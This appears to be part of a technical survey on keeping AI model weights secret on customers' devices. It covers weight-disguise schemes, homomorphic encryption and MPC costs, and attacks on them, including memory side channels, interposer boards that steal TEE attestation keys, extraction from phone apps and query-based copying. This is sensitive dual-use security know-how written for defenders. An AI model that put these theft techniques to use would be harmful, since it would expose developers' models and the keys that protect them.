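These tests covered only the mathematical disguise in each design, and some of the complete systems have further defences. The researchers ran each combination only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point don't show that one disguise is better than another. But the gap between 90% and 62.5% is far too large to be an accident of one run.

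Collapse shows that changing the disguise often can do harm, because each new disguise gives the owner another view of the same weights. With ordinary encryption, changing keys often is good practice because it limits how much data a stolen key can open. Keeping one disguise permanently would not protect ArrowCloak either, since ArrowRevelio needs only a single view.

### What if the model has no public ancestor?

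ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and Collapse all depend on the protected model being derived from a public one. When Liu and colleagues ran ArrowRevelio with an unrelated GPT-2 checkpoint instead of the true ancestor, it matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the rebuilt model answered correctly 51.8% of the time on a task with two possible answers. A company that trains its model from scratch is therefore much safer from these attacks than one that adapts Llama or Qwen.

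Hiding which public model the developer started from offers little protection. The thief can try each candidate with the right dimensions and see how clearly its columns match. On Liu and colleagues' measure of that clarity, the correct model scored 0.805 and the unrelated checkpoint scored 0.009.

*Low-Rank Masking for Single-Server Matrix Multiplication* (Cohen, D'Oliveira and Sprintson, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why prior knowledge matters so much. When a matrix over a finite set of numbers is hidden by a fresh random mask of rank at most $r$, an observer who sees the masked matrix learns that it differs from the original by a matrix of rank at most $r$. If the original consists of random zeros and ones, a mask of rank 10 leaves the observer with less than a 50.05% chance of guessing any one entry. But knowing the public ancestor makes most matrices implausible, and if only one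 plausible matrix differs from the masked one by rank at most $r$, the observer can identify the original.

A model without a public ancestor can still be vulnerable. Collapse can line up the columns and remove the low-rank masks without a public model. This would leave a thief with nearly all the weights, but in an unknown order and at unknown scales. No one has tested whether the thief could then work out the rest from the device's answers.

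In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) attacked the masks on the inputs, which doesn't require a public model. For each fresh mask $m$, the TEE has to know the effect $m\widetilde{W}$. Calculating it during inference takes a full multiplication, and storing enough unused masks takes a lot of memory. To avoid both, a system can prepare a small fixed set of masks and combine them in random proportions. But if the set has ten masks, every combination lies in the same ten-dimensional space.

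Saini and colleagues used this to recover TransLinkGuard's secret shuffle. At one point in each layer, the owner can see the input before and after the TEE masks and shuffles it. With enough of these pairs, the owner can use algebra to find the space that contains the masks, and then the shuffle. Recovering the secrets of one layer of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters took about 6 minutes. At that rate, the model's 32 layers would take a little over three hours one after another. The method also worked at the scale of models with 405 billion parameters. A TEE that never reuses masks avoids the attack but loses much of the speed gained by reusing them.

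The same shortcut weakens protection against an accelerator that gives false answers. In the example with scaled and swapped columns, suppose the accelerator returns $[1\ \ 0]$ instead of $[5.5\ \ 10]$. The TEE undoes the swap and scaling and gets $[0\ \ 2]$. An owner who can see that result learns that the columns were swapped and that the second scale was 0.5. Soter and TSQP guard against false answers by mixing in test inputs for which the TEE already has the correct results. Soter makes all its tests from ten fixed ones, so Saini and colleagues could tell the tests from real inputs, answer the tests correctly and falsify the rest. ArrowRevelio and Collapse don't need false answers, since both assume an owner who only watches.

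### Newer designs

Developers can choose among several designs that came out alongside or after these attacks, mainly Amulet, MOSAIC, AegisGuard and an extended scheme from the Collapse paper. None of them seems to have faced a published attack designed for it. That is a serious gap, because ArrowCloak also looked safe for about a year based on tests against an older attack.

*Amulet* mixes the weights much more thoroughly. Before the model runs, the TEE multiplies each weight matrix by dense random matrices on both sides, and it disguises the inputs to match:

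$$\widetilde{X} = P X Q_{i-1}, \qquad \widetilde{W}_i = Q_{i-1}^{-1} W_i Q_i, \qquad \widetilde{X}\,\widetilde{W}_i = P\,(XW_i)\,Q_i.$$

Each disguised weight is a mixture of the whole original matrix, so the columns no longer keep their directions. Each layer's output also has the right disguise for the next layer, where $Q_i^{-1}$ cancels $Q_i$, so the accelerator can run the entire network without going back to the TEE. The TEE handles only the first input and the final answer.

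Steps such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, don't work on mixed values. Before each of these steps, the accelerator converts the mixture into a shuffled table in which every value appears several times, multiplied by different random positive numbers. Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change a value's sign, so the accelerator can apply ReLU to the table and then restore the mixture.

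Amulet takes 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model on the same laptop GPU. For the image classifiers tested, this was still 8 to 9 times faster than running everything in the TEE. The disguise also makes models larger. ResNet-152, an image classifier, grew from 223 to 677 megabytes. The reported delay leaves out the time the TEE spends preparing fresh masks for every inference, which was 0.72 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 model. *Amulet* tested GPT-2 on classifying reviews, which takes one inference per review. A chatbot runs the model once for every token, so if each run needs new masks, preparing them for a 100-token answer would take 72 seconds.

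*Amulet* claims an information-theoretic proof that the disguised model reveals nothing about the original weights, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. The proof considers each layer separately, then argues that the layers together reveal nothing more. Amulet's formulas for attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, contradict this. For each attention head, the owner can read two disguised matrices, $N^{-1}W_vS$ and $S^{-1}W_oN$, and multiply them:

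$$(N^{-1}W_vS)(S^{-1}W_oN) = N^{-1}(W_vW_o)N.$$

The secret matrix $S$ disappears. The product that remains has the same eigenvalues, a set of numbers characteristic of a matrix, as the private product $W_vW_o$. So the owner does learn something about the weights. A thief with the public ancestor might get further. If fine-tuning has changed $W_vW_o$ only slightly, the public version $A$ and the exposed product $B$ should nearly satisfy

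$$AN = NB,$$

which is a set of linear equations for the secret $N$, and every head in the layer supplies more of them. *Amulet* doesn't report trying this, so it remains unknown whether errors from fine-tuning would defeat it. Until somebody does try, developers shouldn't rely on the proof for a model with a public ancestor.

The extended scheme in Collapse is less drastic. It mixes columns in pairs and rows in pairs, so each exposed column or row combines two originals. Stolen copies averaged 62.2% accuracy against this scheme, no better than copies made without the weights. For one model judging film reviews, however, the stolen copy reached 66.9%, compared with 51.2% for a copy made without the weights.

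The researchers say they do not claim universal security. They used the original version of Collapse, which looks for single columns, and left it to others to build an attack that looks for pairs. GroupCover, a 2024 design, shows what might go wrong. It also mixes groups of weights, but it chooses the groups by how far apart the weights are, so a thief may be able to guess the groups from the public model.

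It is also unclear how much time the extended scheme would save, because the researchers don't report how long the TEE would take to do the same work without the GPU. In their prototype, one block of BERT-base took 903 milliseconds, about the same as with ArrowCloak. The GPU's multiplications took less than 5 of those milliseconds, and disguising, moving and correcting data took the rest. The prototype used Python and sent data between two programs, so a faster implementation would reduce that time.

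MOSAIC, which four researchers released on 31 July 2026, aims to base its security on hard mathematical problems. A summary by zkSecurity identifies these as LWE and a close relative, learning parity with noise. According to Cohen and colleagues, MOSAIC adds further noise to low-rank masks to remove the simple structure that ArrowRevelio exploits, but this makes the corrected results only approximate. MOSAIC's researchers had found a fault in ArrowCloak's argument from LWE, but that doesn't guarantee that their own argument is sound.

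Hiding the weights this way is slow. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a competing system with different guarantees, reports running MOSAIC's code on a model with 72 billion parameters. The disguised weights filled about 290 gigabytes, or 4 bytes per weight, twice the usual size. Each token took 479 milliseconds on three untrusted NVIDIA H200 GPUs plus another 43 on a trusted one, or about two tokens per second. The H200 has its own confidential mode, so a developer whose customer owns such a server could protect all four GPUs in hardware and lose far less speed. MOSAIC would be more useful on machines without that mode, but a laptop or phone would need a much smaller model and a TEE fast enough to do its share of the computation.

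AegisGuard (2025) reduces the TEE's work by protecting less. It is meant for public models with private LoRA adapters, and it keeps in the TEE only the adapters whose exposure would help a thief most. The accelerator runs the other adapters undisguised. Older designs such as DarkneTZ also left some layers readable, and *Amulet* criticises them for exposing whatever those layers had learned. AegisGuard chooses more carefully what to expose, but a developer can measure an adapter's value to a thief only for attacks known at the time, and can't take back the exposed adapters once customers have them.

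## Can a model run while its weights stay encrypted?

Homomorphic encryption lets a device do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. If a developer encrypts a model's weights this way, an untrusted device can run the model without learning them. The secrecy rests on the difficulty of certain mathematical problems. But the model's output is also encrypted, so somebody with the key has to decrypt it. The computation is also so slow that nobody yet uses it to protect the weights of a large language model.

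### Adding up encrypted weights

The simplest schemes are additively homomorphic, which means anyone can add two encrypted numbers, or multiply an encrypted number by a readable one, and the result stays encrypted. These two operations are enough to compute a neuron's weighted sum from encrypted weights and readable inputs.

Suppose a neuron's weights are 3 and 5, and the device's inputs are 2 and 4. The Paillier scheme, which dates from 1999, can compute the sum. With numbers far too small for real use, it works like this:

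1. The developer picks two secret primes, 5 and 7, and publishes their product, 35. To encrypt a number $m$, the developer picks a random number $r$ and computes $(1 + 35m)\,r^{35} \bmod 35^2$, the remainder after dividing by 1,225.
2. With $r = 2$ for the first weight and $r = 3$ for the second, the encrypted weights are 683 and 257. The developer puts these on the device.
3. In this scheme, multiplying two encrypted numbers adds the hidden ones, and raising an encrypted number to a power multiplies the hidden one by that power. The device therefore computes

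$$683^2 \times 257^4 \bmod 1225 = 914.$$

4. Someone who knows the primes decrypts 914 by computing $914^{12} \bmod 1225 = 1121$, then $(1121 - 1)/35 = 32$, and finally $3 \times 32 \bmod 35 = 26$. The 12 and the 3 both come from the secret primes.

The answer is right, since $2 \times 3 + 4 \times 5 = 26$, and the device has handled only 683, 257 and 914. Real keys use primes with hundreds of digits, which nobody can feasibly recover from their product. Weights often take only a few hundred values, so without the random $r$, the device's owner could encrypt every possible weight and look for matches.

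### Who decrypts the answer?

The device can't use the encrypted output, 914, until somebody decrypts it. The developer can't give the device the key, because the key that decrypts 914 to 26 also decrypts the encrypted weight, 683, to 3. Anyone may have the encrypted weights, so to pair the model with particular devices, the developer must control whose outputs get decrypted.

In *Can model inference only work on certain device (no network)?*, a developer with the username w_m asked Zama, which makes homomorphic encryption software, how to stop people from copying a model off an offline iPad. Zama's staff replied that encrypting the weights would keep them secret, but that anyone could still copy the encrypted model and run it elsewhere. Homomorphic encryption alone therefore doesn't tie a model to a particular device.

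One option is for the developer to decrypt the answers. In *Security for Distributed Machine Learning based Software*, Gomez, Ibarrondo and colleagues propose that the device send each encrypted answer to the developer's server, which has the private key. The developer can then count queries or cut off a customer, but the device needs a connection for every answer, and the developer sees every answer.

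Alternatively, a TEE on the device could hold the key. The device would then work offline, and the TEE would need little memory because it decrypts only a short result. But the developer would have to deliver this key as carefully as an ordinary model key, since anyone who extracted it could decrypt all the weights. The owner could also run the encrypted model on a faster computer and bring only the results to the authorised device.

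Whoever holds the key also has to be careful about what they decrypt. In the example, the owner could submit 683 in place of 914 and get back the first weight. Checking submissions against a list of the encrypted weights wouldn't prevent this, because the owner can multiply 683 by 607, an encryption of zero, and get 531, which also decrypts to 3. *SONNI* (2025) describes a similar attack on services that run a model on a client's encrypted data. A dishonest server returns encrypted model parameters instead of the answer, and the model's provider can't tell.

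With a 2,048-bit key, the owner could pack about 250 eight-bit weights into one false answer. The key holder can slow this down by returning only a label. A choice among ten labels reveals at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, so each eight-bit weight would take at least three queries. The owner could instead prove cryptographically that the result came from the agreed network, but producing the proof would make an already slow computation slower.

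Program obfuscation would remove the need for a key holder. The developer would put the key inside a program that runs the network and decrypts only the final answer, then scramble the program so that nobody could extract the key. Cryptographers have designs for a general form of this, called indistinguishability obfuscation, in which nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally large programs that do the same thing. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) describes such obfuscation as far from practical, even though it estimates that its design makes one step at least $2^{118}$ times faster. Another step still accounts for most of the computation. PSE's *Machina iO*, a 2026 research roadmap, sets a target of programs with 64 or more bits of input, enough for eight characters of text, and lists the work as 10% complete. A prompt can be thousands of times longer, and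 including the model would make the program enormous.

### From one neuron to a network

An additive scheme can handle only the first layer. That layer's outputs are encrypted, so the next layer has to multiply encrypted weights by encrypted inputs. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) allows this, but each encrypted number contains random noise that grows with every operation, especially multiplication. If the noise grows too large, decryption fails. Bootstrapping reduces the noise, but it is slow. FHE schemes built on addition and multiplication also can't compute ReLU or softmax directly, so developers replace such functions with polynomials.

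Gomez and colleagues measured the overhead of running a model with encrypted weights on an NVIDIA Jetson TX2, a small board, using a December 2018 version of Microsoft's SEAL library. They took a 9.6 MB image classifier and left its early layers unencrypted, because these extract general features and have little commercial value. They encrypted some or all of the later layers, and in one version replaced ReLU with $x^2 + 2x$, which barely affected accuracy. The ranges cover three levels of security.

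| Encrypted part | Size of encrypted model | Time per image, readable features | Time per image, encrypted features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 MB | 0.09 seconds | Not applicable |
| Last layer | 79–158 MB | 2.1–4.5 seconds | 19–40 seconds |
| All later layers, without ReLU | 2.5–4.4 GB | 33–90 seconds | 272–836 seconds |
| All later layers, with $x^2 + 2x$ | 6.4–11 GB | 175–1,221 seconds | 1,049–5,627 seconds |

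The third column applies to a developer who wants to hide only the weights. Even at its fastest, the version in the last row took about 2,000 times as long as the unprotected model. Gomez and colleagues ran the encryption on the board's main processor, and newer software on GPUs would be much faster.

A language model would still be hard to store. Most FHE work on language models uses a scheme called CKKS, which packs many values into one encrypted block. At best, it stores two large numbers for each packed value. If each has 100 bits, roughly enough for one multiplication, the weights of Llama-3-8B take up

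$$8 \times 10^9 \times 2 \times 100\ \text{bits} = 200\ \text{GB}$$

before any compression, compared with 16 GB in the usual 16-bit form. Weights that have to survive more multiplications need larger numbers.

Zama's *360 Privacy for Machine Learning* advises against encrypting the weights, because multiplying two encrypted numbers is orders of magnitude slower than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one. It recommends keeping readable weights on a server that the company trusts. This protects the model only because the model never goes to the customer.

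### Speeds for encrypted prompts

Much faster results exist for language models, but they generally come from the opposite setting, in which the user encrypts the prompt with their own key, a server with readable weights runs the model on the encrypted prompt, and the user decrypts the answer. *Crypto-Nets* (Xie, Bilenko and Finley, 2014) proposed this for cases such as a patient's medical files, which regulations may forbid a hospital to reveal. The better-known *CryptoNets* followed in 2016. *nGraph-HE* (2018) mentions the reverse, with a private model and readable data, but most researchers have continued to encrypt the data. *FHEON* (2025), a framework for building networks that run on encrypted data, could in principle be extended to encrypted weights, but its developers chose not to pursue this.

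These are among the best recent results. In each case, whoever runs the computation can read the weights.

| Model | Hardware | Time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Eight RTX 4090 GPUs | 85 seconds for the prompt, then 33 seconds per token | Park and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | One H100 GPU | 366 seconds for a 128-token prompt | Fan and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | Eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | 21.6 seconds for a 128-token prompt | You and colleagues |
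| BERT-Base | Eight H100 GPUs | 4.9 seconds per query | You and colleagues |

*Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accepts prompts of up to 4,096 tokens but encrypts only the last 128. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly that it does not protect the weights. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) got its speed by automatically dividing the work among GPUs. In all these systems, the user sends the encrypted prompt and some public keys, then waits for the encrypted answer, so the network matters much less than the computation.

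Even these systems are slow. Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Private LLM Inference using Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, estimate that encrypted inference is roughly four orders of magnitude slower than ordinary inference. Encrypting the weights would probably widen the gap. When only the prompt is encrypted, most of a language model's multiplications involve an unencrypted weight, which makes them faster to compute. When the weights are encrypted, nearly all the multiplications after the first layer involve two encrypted numbers.

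### Computing jointly with the developer

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) suits secret weights better. The developer and the device run the model together by exchanging disguised numbers, and neither sees the other's data. To multiply the developer's weight, 3, by the device's input, 2, they can use random numbers from a helper:

1. The helper gives the developer 7 and 11, and gives the device 4 and 17. The numbers are random except that $7 \times 4 = 11 + 17$.
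2. The developer subtracts 7 from the weight and sends the device $3 - 7 = -4$. The device subtracts 4 from its input and sends the developer $2 - 4 = -2$.
3. The developer computes $11 + 7 \times (-2) = -3$, and the device computes $17 + (-4) \times 2 = 9$.

The two results add up to the correct product, 6, but neither side knows that total. They can do the same for $5 \times 4$, and each side can then add up its own results, which gives them two shares of 26. Real systems take remainders after dividing by a large number, so the messages look completely random. At the end, the developer sends its share of the model's answer to the device, which adds it to its own share. Nobody needs a decryption key, but the developer has to take part in every query.

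Multiplying by a weight matrix takes one exchange of messages. Steps such as softmax take many, and account for most of the running time. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, examined 62 systems based on MPC, homomorphic encryption or both, of which 49 protect the weights as well as the input. They give these figures for three leading designs, running models in the range of 7 to 13 billion parameters:

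| System | Who takes part | Time per token | Data exchanged per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA (2024) | Two parties with GPUs, plus a dealer who prepares keys | 23–38 seconds, without preparation | 12–19 GB, plus 255–419 GB of keys |
| PUMA (2023) | Three parties on a 20-gigabit network | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB |
| BumbleBee (2025) | Two parties without GPUs | 832 seconds | 5.6 GB |

These figures are only a rough guide to which design is best. Das and colleagues found that only one of the 1,891 pairs among the 62 systems could be compared directly, because researchers make different assumptions about attackers and networks and include different steps in their timings. They also found that the largest model run with full conventional protection has stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024. They project that a 70-billion-parameter model would take about two minutes per token with SIGMA's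 method, again not counting preparation, and 2.3 hours per token with BumbleBee's.

BumbleBee comes closest to needing only the developer and the customer. At its published speed, a 100-token answer would take 23 hours and 560 GB of traffic. On a 100-megabit connection, just sending the data for each token would take seven and a half minutes. SIGMA computes faster, but each query needs new keys, and delivering even 255 GB of them over that connection would take nearly six hours. *FuseFSS* (2026), a newer design of SIGMA's type, still needs new keys for every inference. In its tests, each party used an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, which rules out phones and most laptops.

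The security is also limited if the device's owner is the suspected thief. Of the 62 systems, 55 assume that every participant follows the protocol, though participants may try to learn from the messages. Only 4 are designed to withstand a participant who breaks the protocol. SIGMA and PUMA also need an extra party who won't conspire with the others.

If the developer's server has to help generate every token anyway, running the whole model there is far cheaper than using secure multi-party computation (MPC) and exposes no weights. MPC makes sense only if the customer also refuses to show the developer any data and will accept slower responses.

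### Keeping only the private layers back

Developers can reduce the computation needed by shipping most of the model unencrypted and keeping the valuable layers private on their own server. Zama's staff suggested this to w_m, though it would not have worked on an offline iPad. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) applies the idea to a fine-tuned model. The device encrypts the values going into a private layer and sends them to the server, which multiplies them by its unencrypted weights. The server returns the encrypted product, and the device decrypts it and continues running the model. Each use of a private layer takes two communications, and the server receives the user's data only in encrypted form.

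But the device's owner sees the private layer's inputs and outputs, and can solve for its weights just as in split inference without masks. Solving for a layer with 4,096 rows takes 4,096 independent inputs, and each token of a prompt can supply one, so a few long prompts might be enough. The encryption doesn't prevent this because it only protects the user's data from the server. The developer would have to limit queries strictly, or keep several consecutive layers on the server so that the owner never sees the result of one multiplication on its own.

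## How are protected models extracted in practice?

Researchers who extract protected models rarely break the encryption. On phones, they usually wait for an app to decrypt its own model and then copy it from memory. On servers with a TEE, they have exploited patterns in encrypted memory or attached a cheap circuit board to the memory. Anyone who can query a model can also train a copy from its answers. Almost all the evidence comes from researchers attacking apps and machines, so it shows what attackers can do but gives little indication of how often thieves do it.

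### Copying models out of phone apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) was the first large count, and later studies still use it as a baseline. It covered 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) did not encrypt their models, so anyone could unpack the app and take the model file. Encryption was least common on Google Play, where only 26% of the apps with models encrypted them.

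To recognise encrypted files, the researchers measured entropy, which is high when a file looks random:

$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the file's bytes that have the value $i$. The score reaches its maximum of 8 when all 256 values are equally common. Unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5, and the researchers counted a model as encrypted if it scored above 7.99 and wasn't just compressed.

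The researchers then imitated a moderately skilled thief who installs an app on their own phone, makes it run its model, and searches the app's memory with standard tools. Of 82 apps with apparently encrypted models, they got the model to run in 29 and recovered it from 18 of those, or 62%, though the paper gives 66%. Some of the other apps required a local bank account or phone number, which wouldn't stop a local thief.

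Additional encryption didn't prevent extraction. One lending app encrypted its models individually, then encrypted the archive that held them. Another app encrypted both its model and the code that ran it. Sun and colleagues recovered the models from both apps, because each app had to undo all its encryption before it could use them. Most of the apps also left the decrypted model in memory until they had finished using it, which gave an attacker plenty of time to copy it.

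Many app developers buy face or document recognition from specialist companies, so the same model turns up in many apps. The 18 recovered models affected 347 apps, about 40% of the apps with encrypted models. The researchers chose some models because they were widely shared, so neither the 40% nor the 62% describes a typical app. They warned 12 large companies. Five replied, and two of those said they knew of no practical way to protect their models.

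A newer study, *THEMIS* (2025), searched 63,121 apps on Google Play and found 403 with TensorFlow Lite models. These apps held 1,345 unencrypted models and only 21 encrypted ones. *THEMIS* extracted all the unencrypted models and 19 of the encrypted ones, whereas the older method of Sun and colleagues worked on 7 of the 21. In five apps examined closely, extraction took about a minute at most. *THEMIS* may have missed some encrypted models, because it covers a single format and looks for models by their usual file names, which an encrypted model may not have. Its low count therefore doesn't prove that developers have become more careless.

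The July 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues relies on such earlier studies and does not include a new count of encrypted apps. The best figures therefore describe mostly small models for images and speech, and may not hold for the language models that phones have begun to run. The survey reports that a tool called DynaMO, which disguises a model's operations in linked pairs, reduced the share of weights that attackers could extract from 98.76% to 52.52% but increased memory use by 28%. Huang and colleagues note that a disguised model must still give the original answers when the app runs, and attackers can study it then. They also consider theft far from trivial when a developer uses unusual encryption or unusual software to run the model.

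### Using a model without reading it

An attacker who can't reach the weights may still be able to use the model. Pastuszak, who tested Core ML for the security company SecuRing in January 2026, couldn't get the key out of Apple's heavily disguised delivery system. Instead, he attached a debugger, a tool for inspecting and controlling a running program, to a running app and traced where it passes inputs to Core ML. He then called the prediction function with his own inputs and got predictions from the encrypted model.

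Core ML kept the weights secret in this test, but it didn't control who used them. Apple's software decrypts the model for the app, and whoever controls the running app can send requests through it. They need a working copy of the app and can't retrain the model or convert it for an Android phone, but they can collect its answers and use it for purposes the developer never agreed to. Pastuszak doesn't report searching the phone's memory for the decrypted weights, so his test doesn't show whether they are as exposed there as on Android.

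The same approach works on a large scale. *DeMistify*, by Ren, Zuo and colleagues, describes a tool that finds the functions through which an Android app uses its model, then calls them with new inputs. The app's own code performs any licence check as usual, so the tool doesn't have to defeat it. The tool got meaningful answers from 1,250 (83%) of 1,511 popular apps from September 2021. It worked on 88% of the 821 apps that stored their models in custom formats, which an outsider would struggle to read.

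Ren and colleagues warn that an attacker could run such an app on a rented server and offer its answers to the public. The attacker might then compete with the developer without ever seeing the weights. Tying the model to one app doesn't prevent this, because the attacker uses that app. The developer would have to find the abuse and stop supplying keys to the devices involved, which requires a scheme with individual permissions.

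### Patterns in encrypted memory

Attackers can't copy the weights from ordinary memory if the weights never leave a TEE, so they look for side channels. These are unintended signals such as timing, power use or the order in which a program accesses memory.

Many server processors encrypt the TEE's memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always has the same encrypted form. Suppose a block of memory holds 0, then 7, then 0 again, and an observer sees the encrypted values K4, 9T and K4. The observer can't decrypt K4 but knows that the first and third values are equal. Neural networks produce many repeated values. ReLU, for example, replaces every negative number with zero.

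*HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) infers a model's weights from patterns in encrypted memory. The attacker manages the server's virtual machines and can see this memory but can't decrypt it. A hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network, turns the observed patterns into weights. The attacker doesn't need valid input data or knowledge of the stolen network's structure. The researchers generated more than 8,000 sets of weights, which reached 77% to 97% accuracy on test data.

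These weights do the same job as the originals but aren't identical to them. The best of them would be good enough for a thief who wants a working classifier. It is much less clear whether the method could rebuild a language model with billions of weights, because small errors might accumulate over a long answer.

Intel's SGX has a related weakness. The operating system can't read a program inside SGX, but it can observe which parts of memory the program uses. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) shows that an attacker can recover weights and biases by observing memory use during the functions applied after each neuron's sum. The paper attributes this to machine-learning libraries, which are less carefully protected against side channels than encryption software.

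Both attacks require control of the server's software but no contact with the hardware, so an intruder could carry them out remotely. Measuring power requires physical access to the device and may reveal less. Huang and colleagues describe an attack that used a power monitor to identify the architecture of a model running on a phone, which is far less valuable than the model's weights. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that extracting weights from power measurements is harder than people think.

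On phones, an attacker may be able to get into the protected memory without a side channel, by exploiting a security flaw in TrustZone software. Abdollahi and colleagues note that such flaws have already led to serious attacks.

### A circuit board beside the memory chips

Three attacks in 2025 used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and its memory. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and its successor, TEE.fail.

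| Attack | Cost of equipment | Access needed | Systems affected | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under $50 | The server's motherboard | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Readable SGX memory, and false attestation on AMD |
| WireTap | About $1,000 | The server's hardware | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 | SGX attestation keys |
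| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | The server's hardware and its operating system kernel | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5, with DDR5 | Intel attestation keys, and other secret keys on both makers' chips |

DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory chips. SEV-SNP is AMD's technology for protecting whole virtual machines, like Intel's TDX.

Battering RAM uses a board that interferes with the server's memory. Its designers explain on a website about the attack, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), that the board behaves normally while the server starts, so it passes the startup checks. Later it redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, explains that this works because the processor encrypts its memory without checking that the data it gets back is current and unaltered. The attacker can therefore substitute old or foreign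 data, and can eventually read and write anything in SGX memory.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack using a board that reads a server's memory traffic without changing it. The researchers built the board from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron, although earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The board covers only one of the server's many memory channels, so the attacker also alters the operating system to send the needed data through that channel. While the processor signs an attestation report, it looks up numbers in a table in encrypted memory. Each entry keeps the same encrypted form, so the attacker can work out which entries the processor used and, from those, the signing key.

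The attack needs only one signature. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a report that it takes three minutes, presumably not counting the time to build the board and prepare the server. AMD had tried to stop attacks like Yuan and colleagues' by hiding encrypted memory from the software that manages virtual machines. This doesn't hide the encrypted data on the wires, so Chuang and colleagues could still recover signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 chips.

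Neither Intel nor AMD promises a fix. Intel (2025) responded to the first two attacks by stressing that they assume direct access to the hardware. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains that such attacks are out of scope and lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, for the same reason. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a software update can't change how its current processors encrypt memory.

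KU Leuven warns that maintenance staff could carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace, even in a guarded data centre. A bank that runs a developer's model on its own servers controls the operating system and can open the case, so all it still needs for the attacks is a thousand dollars' worth of parts and the skill to use them.

### What a stolen attestation key opens

In Intel's scheme, each processor has a Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the keys that sign its attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from a machine that passed Intel's checks as fully up to date. They could then create their own attestation keys and sign any report on a computer without a TEE. Such a report would pass a key broker's checks, including the check for missing security updates, and the broker would release the model key to the attacker.

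Asking for a second report from the graphics processor (GPU) doesn't necessarily help. None of the three attacks reads an NVIDIA GPU's memory, but Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They passed NVIDIA's attestation while running a language model chat program outside any TEE. A GPU's report is convincing only if something trustworthy ties it to the machine requesting the key, and the forged Intel report could not provide that link.

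A thief with one stolen key can open every model whose broker accepts that processor, regardless of who developed the model, until the chip maker revokes the certificate or the brokers stop accepting it. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept only listed processors in places known to be secure, much as TEE Anchor does, but this rules out machines in a suspected customer's building.

Protecting the attestation keys better wouldn't be enough either, because an attacker can skip attestation and take secrets directly from the protected program. The researchers did this to Secret, a blockchain network that runs private programs in SGX. They took a private key from the program on one machine and used it to get the master key shared by the whole network. A server's owner could presumably try to take a model key in the same way after the broker had properly delivered it.

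### Copying a model from its answers

Black-box extraction needs no key and no flaw in the hardware, only the readable answers that every customer receives. Some attackers use these to recover the network's actual function. Take a single neuron followed by ReLU,

$$f(x) = \max(0,\ 3x - 6).$$

An attacker who doesn't know the 3 and the 6 asks for $f(4)$ and $f(5)$ and receives 6 and 9. The output rises by 3 when the input rises by 1, so the weight is 3. Since $3 \times 4 = 12$ and $f(4) = 6$, the bias is $-6$. A real network has many layers of such neurons, which makes the problem much harder. Even so, *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that attackers with access to a network's raw output have built functionally equivalent copies.

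A developer can make this harder by returning only a label, such as "crack" or "no crack", without the scores. If the label depends on whether a neuron's output, $3x - 6$, is positive, the attacker can search for the input where the label changes. Each query can halve the range, so twenty queries narrow it by a factor of about a million. The attacker learns that the change happens at 2, but not whether the neuron computes $3x - 6$ or $x - 2$. Researchers used to regard returning only labels as a strong defence. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024) reports that attackers have since copied networks from labels with high fidelity. An attacker who holds the device can also combine label queries with side-channel measurements, as the paper's own strategy does.

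The number of queries depends on how exact the copy must be. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* puts an older family of attacks at around 100 queries per parameter for simple classifiers. At that rate, a network with a million parameters takes 100 million queries. If the device answers 100 queries a second, this takes

$$\frac{100 \times 10^6}{100} = 10^6\ \text{seconds},$$

or less than 12 days. A language model with 8 billion parameters would take about 250 years. Copying by this method is therefore realistic only for small models.

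A thief who only needs a useful copy can start from a public model and train it on the protected model's answers. This takes far fewer queries than making an exact copy, but the results vary. In the Collapse tests, a thief without the weights and with only a small set of answers made copies that averaged 62.5% accuracy, which would be hard to sell. More answers should improve the copy, but how quickly depends on the task.

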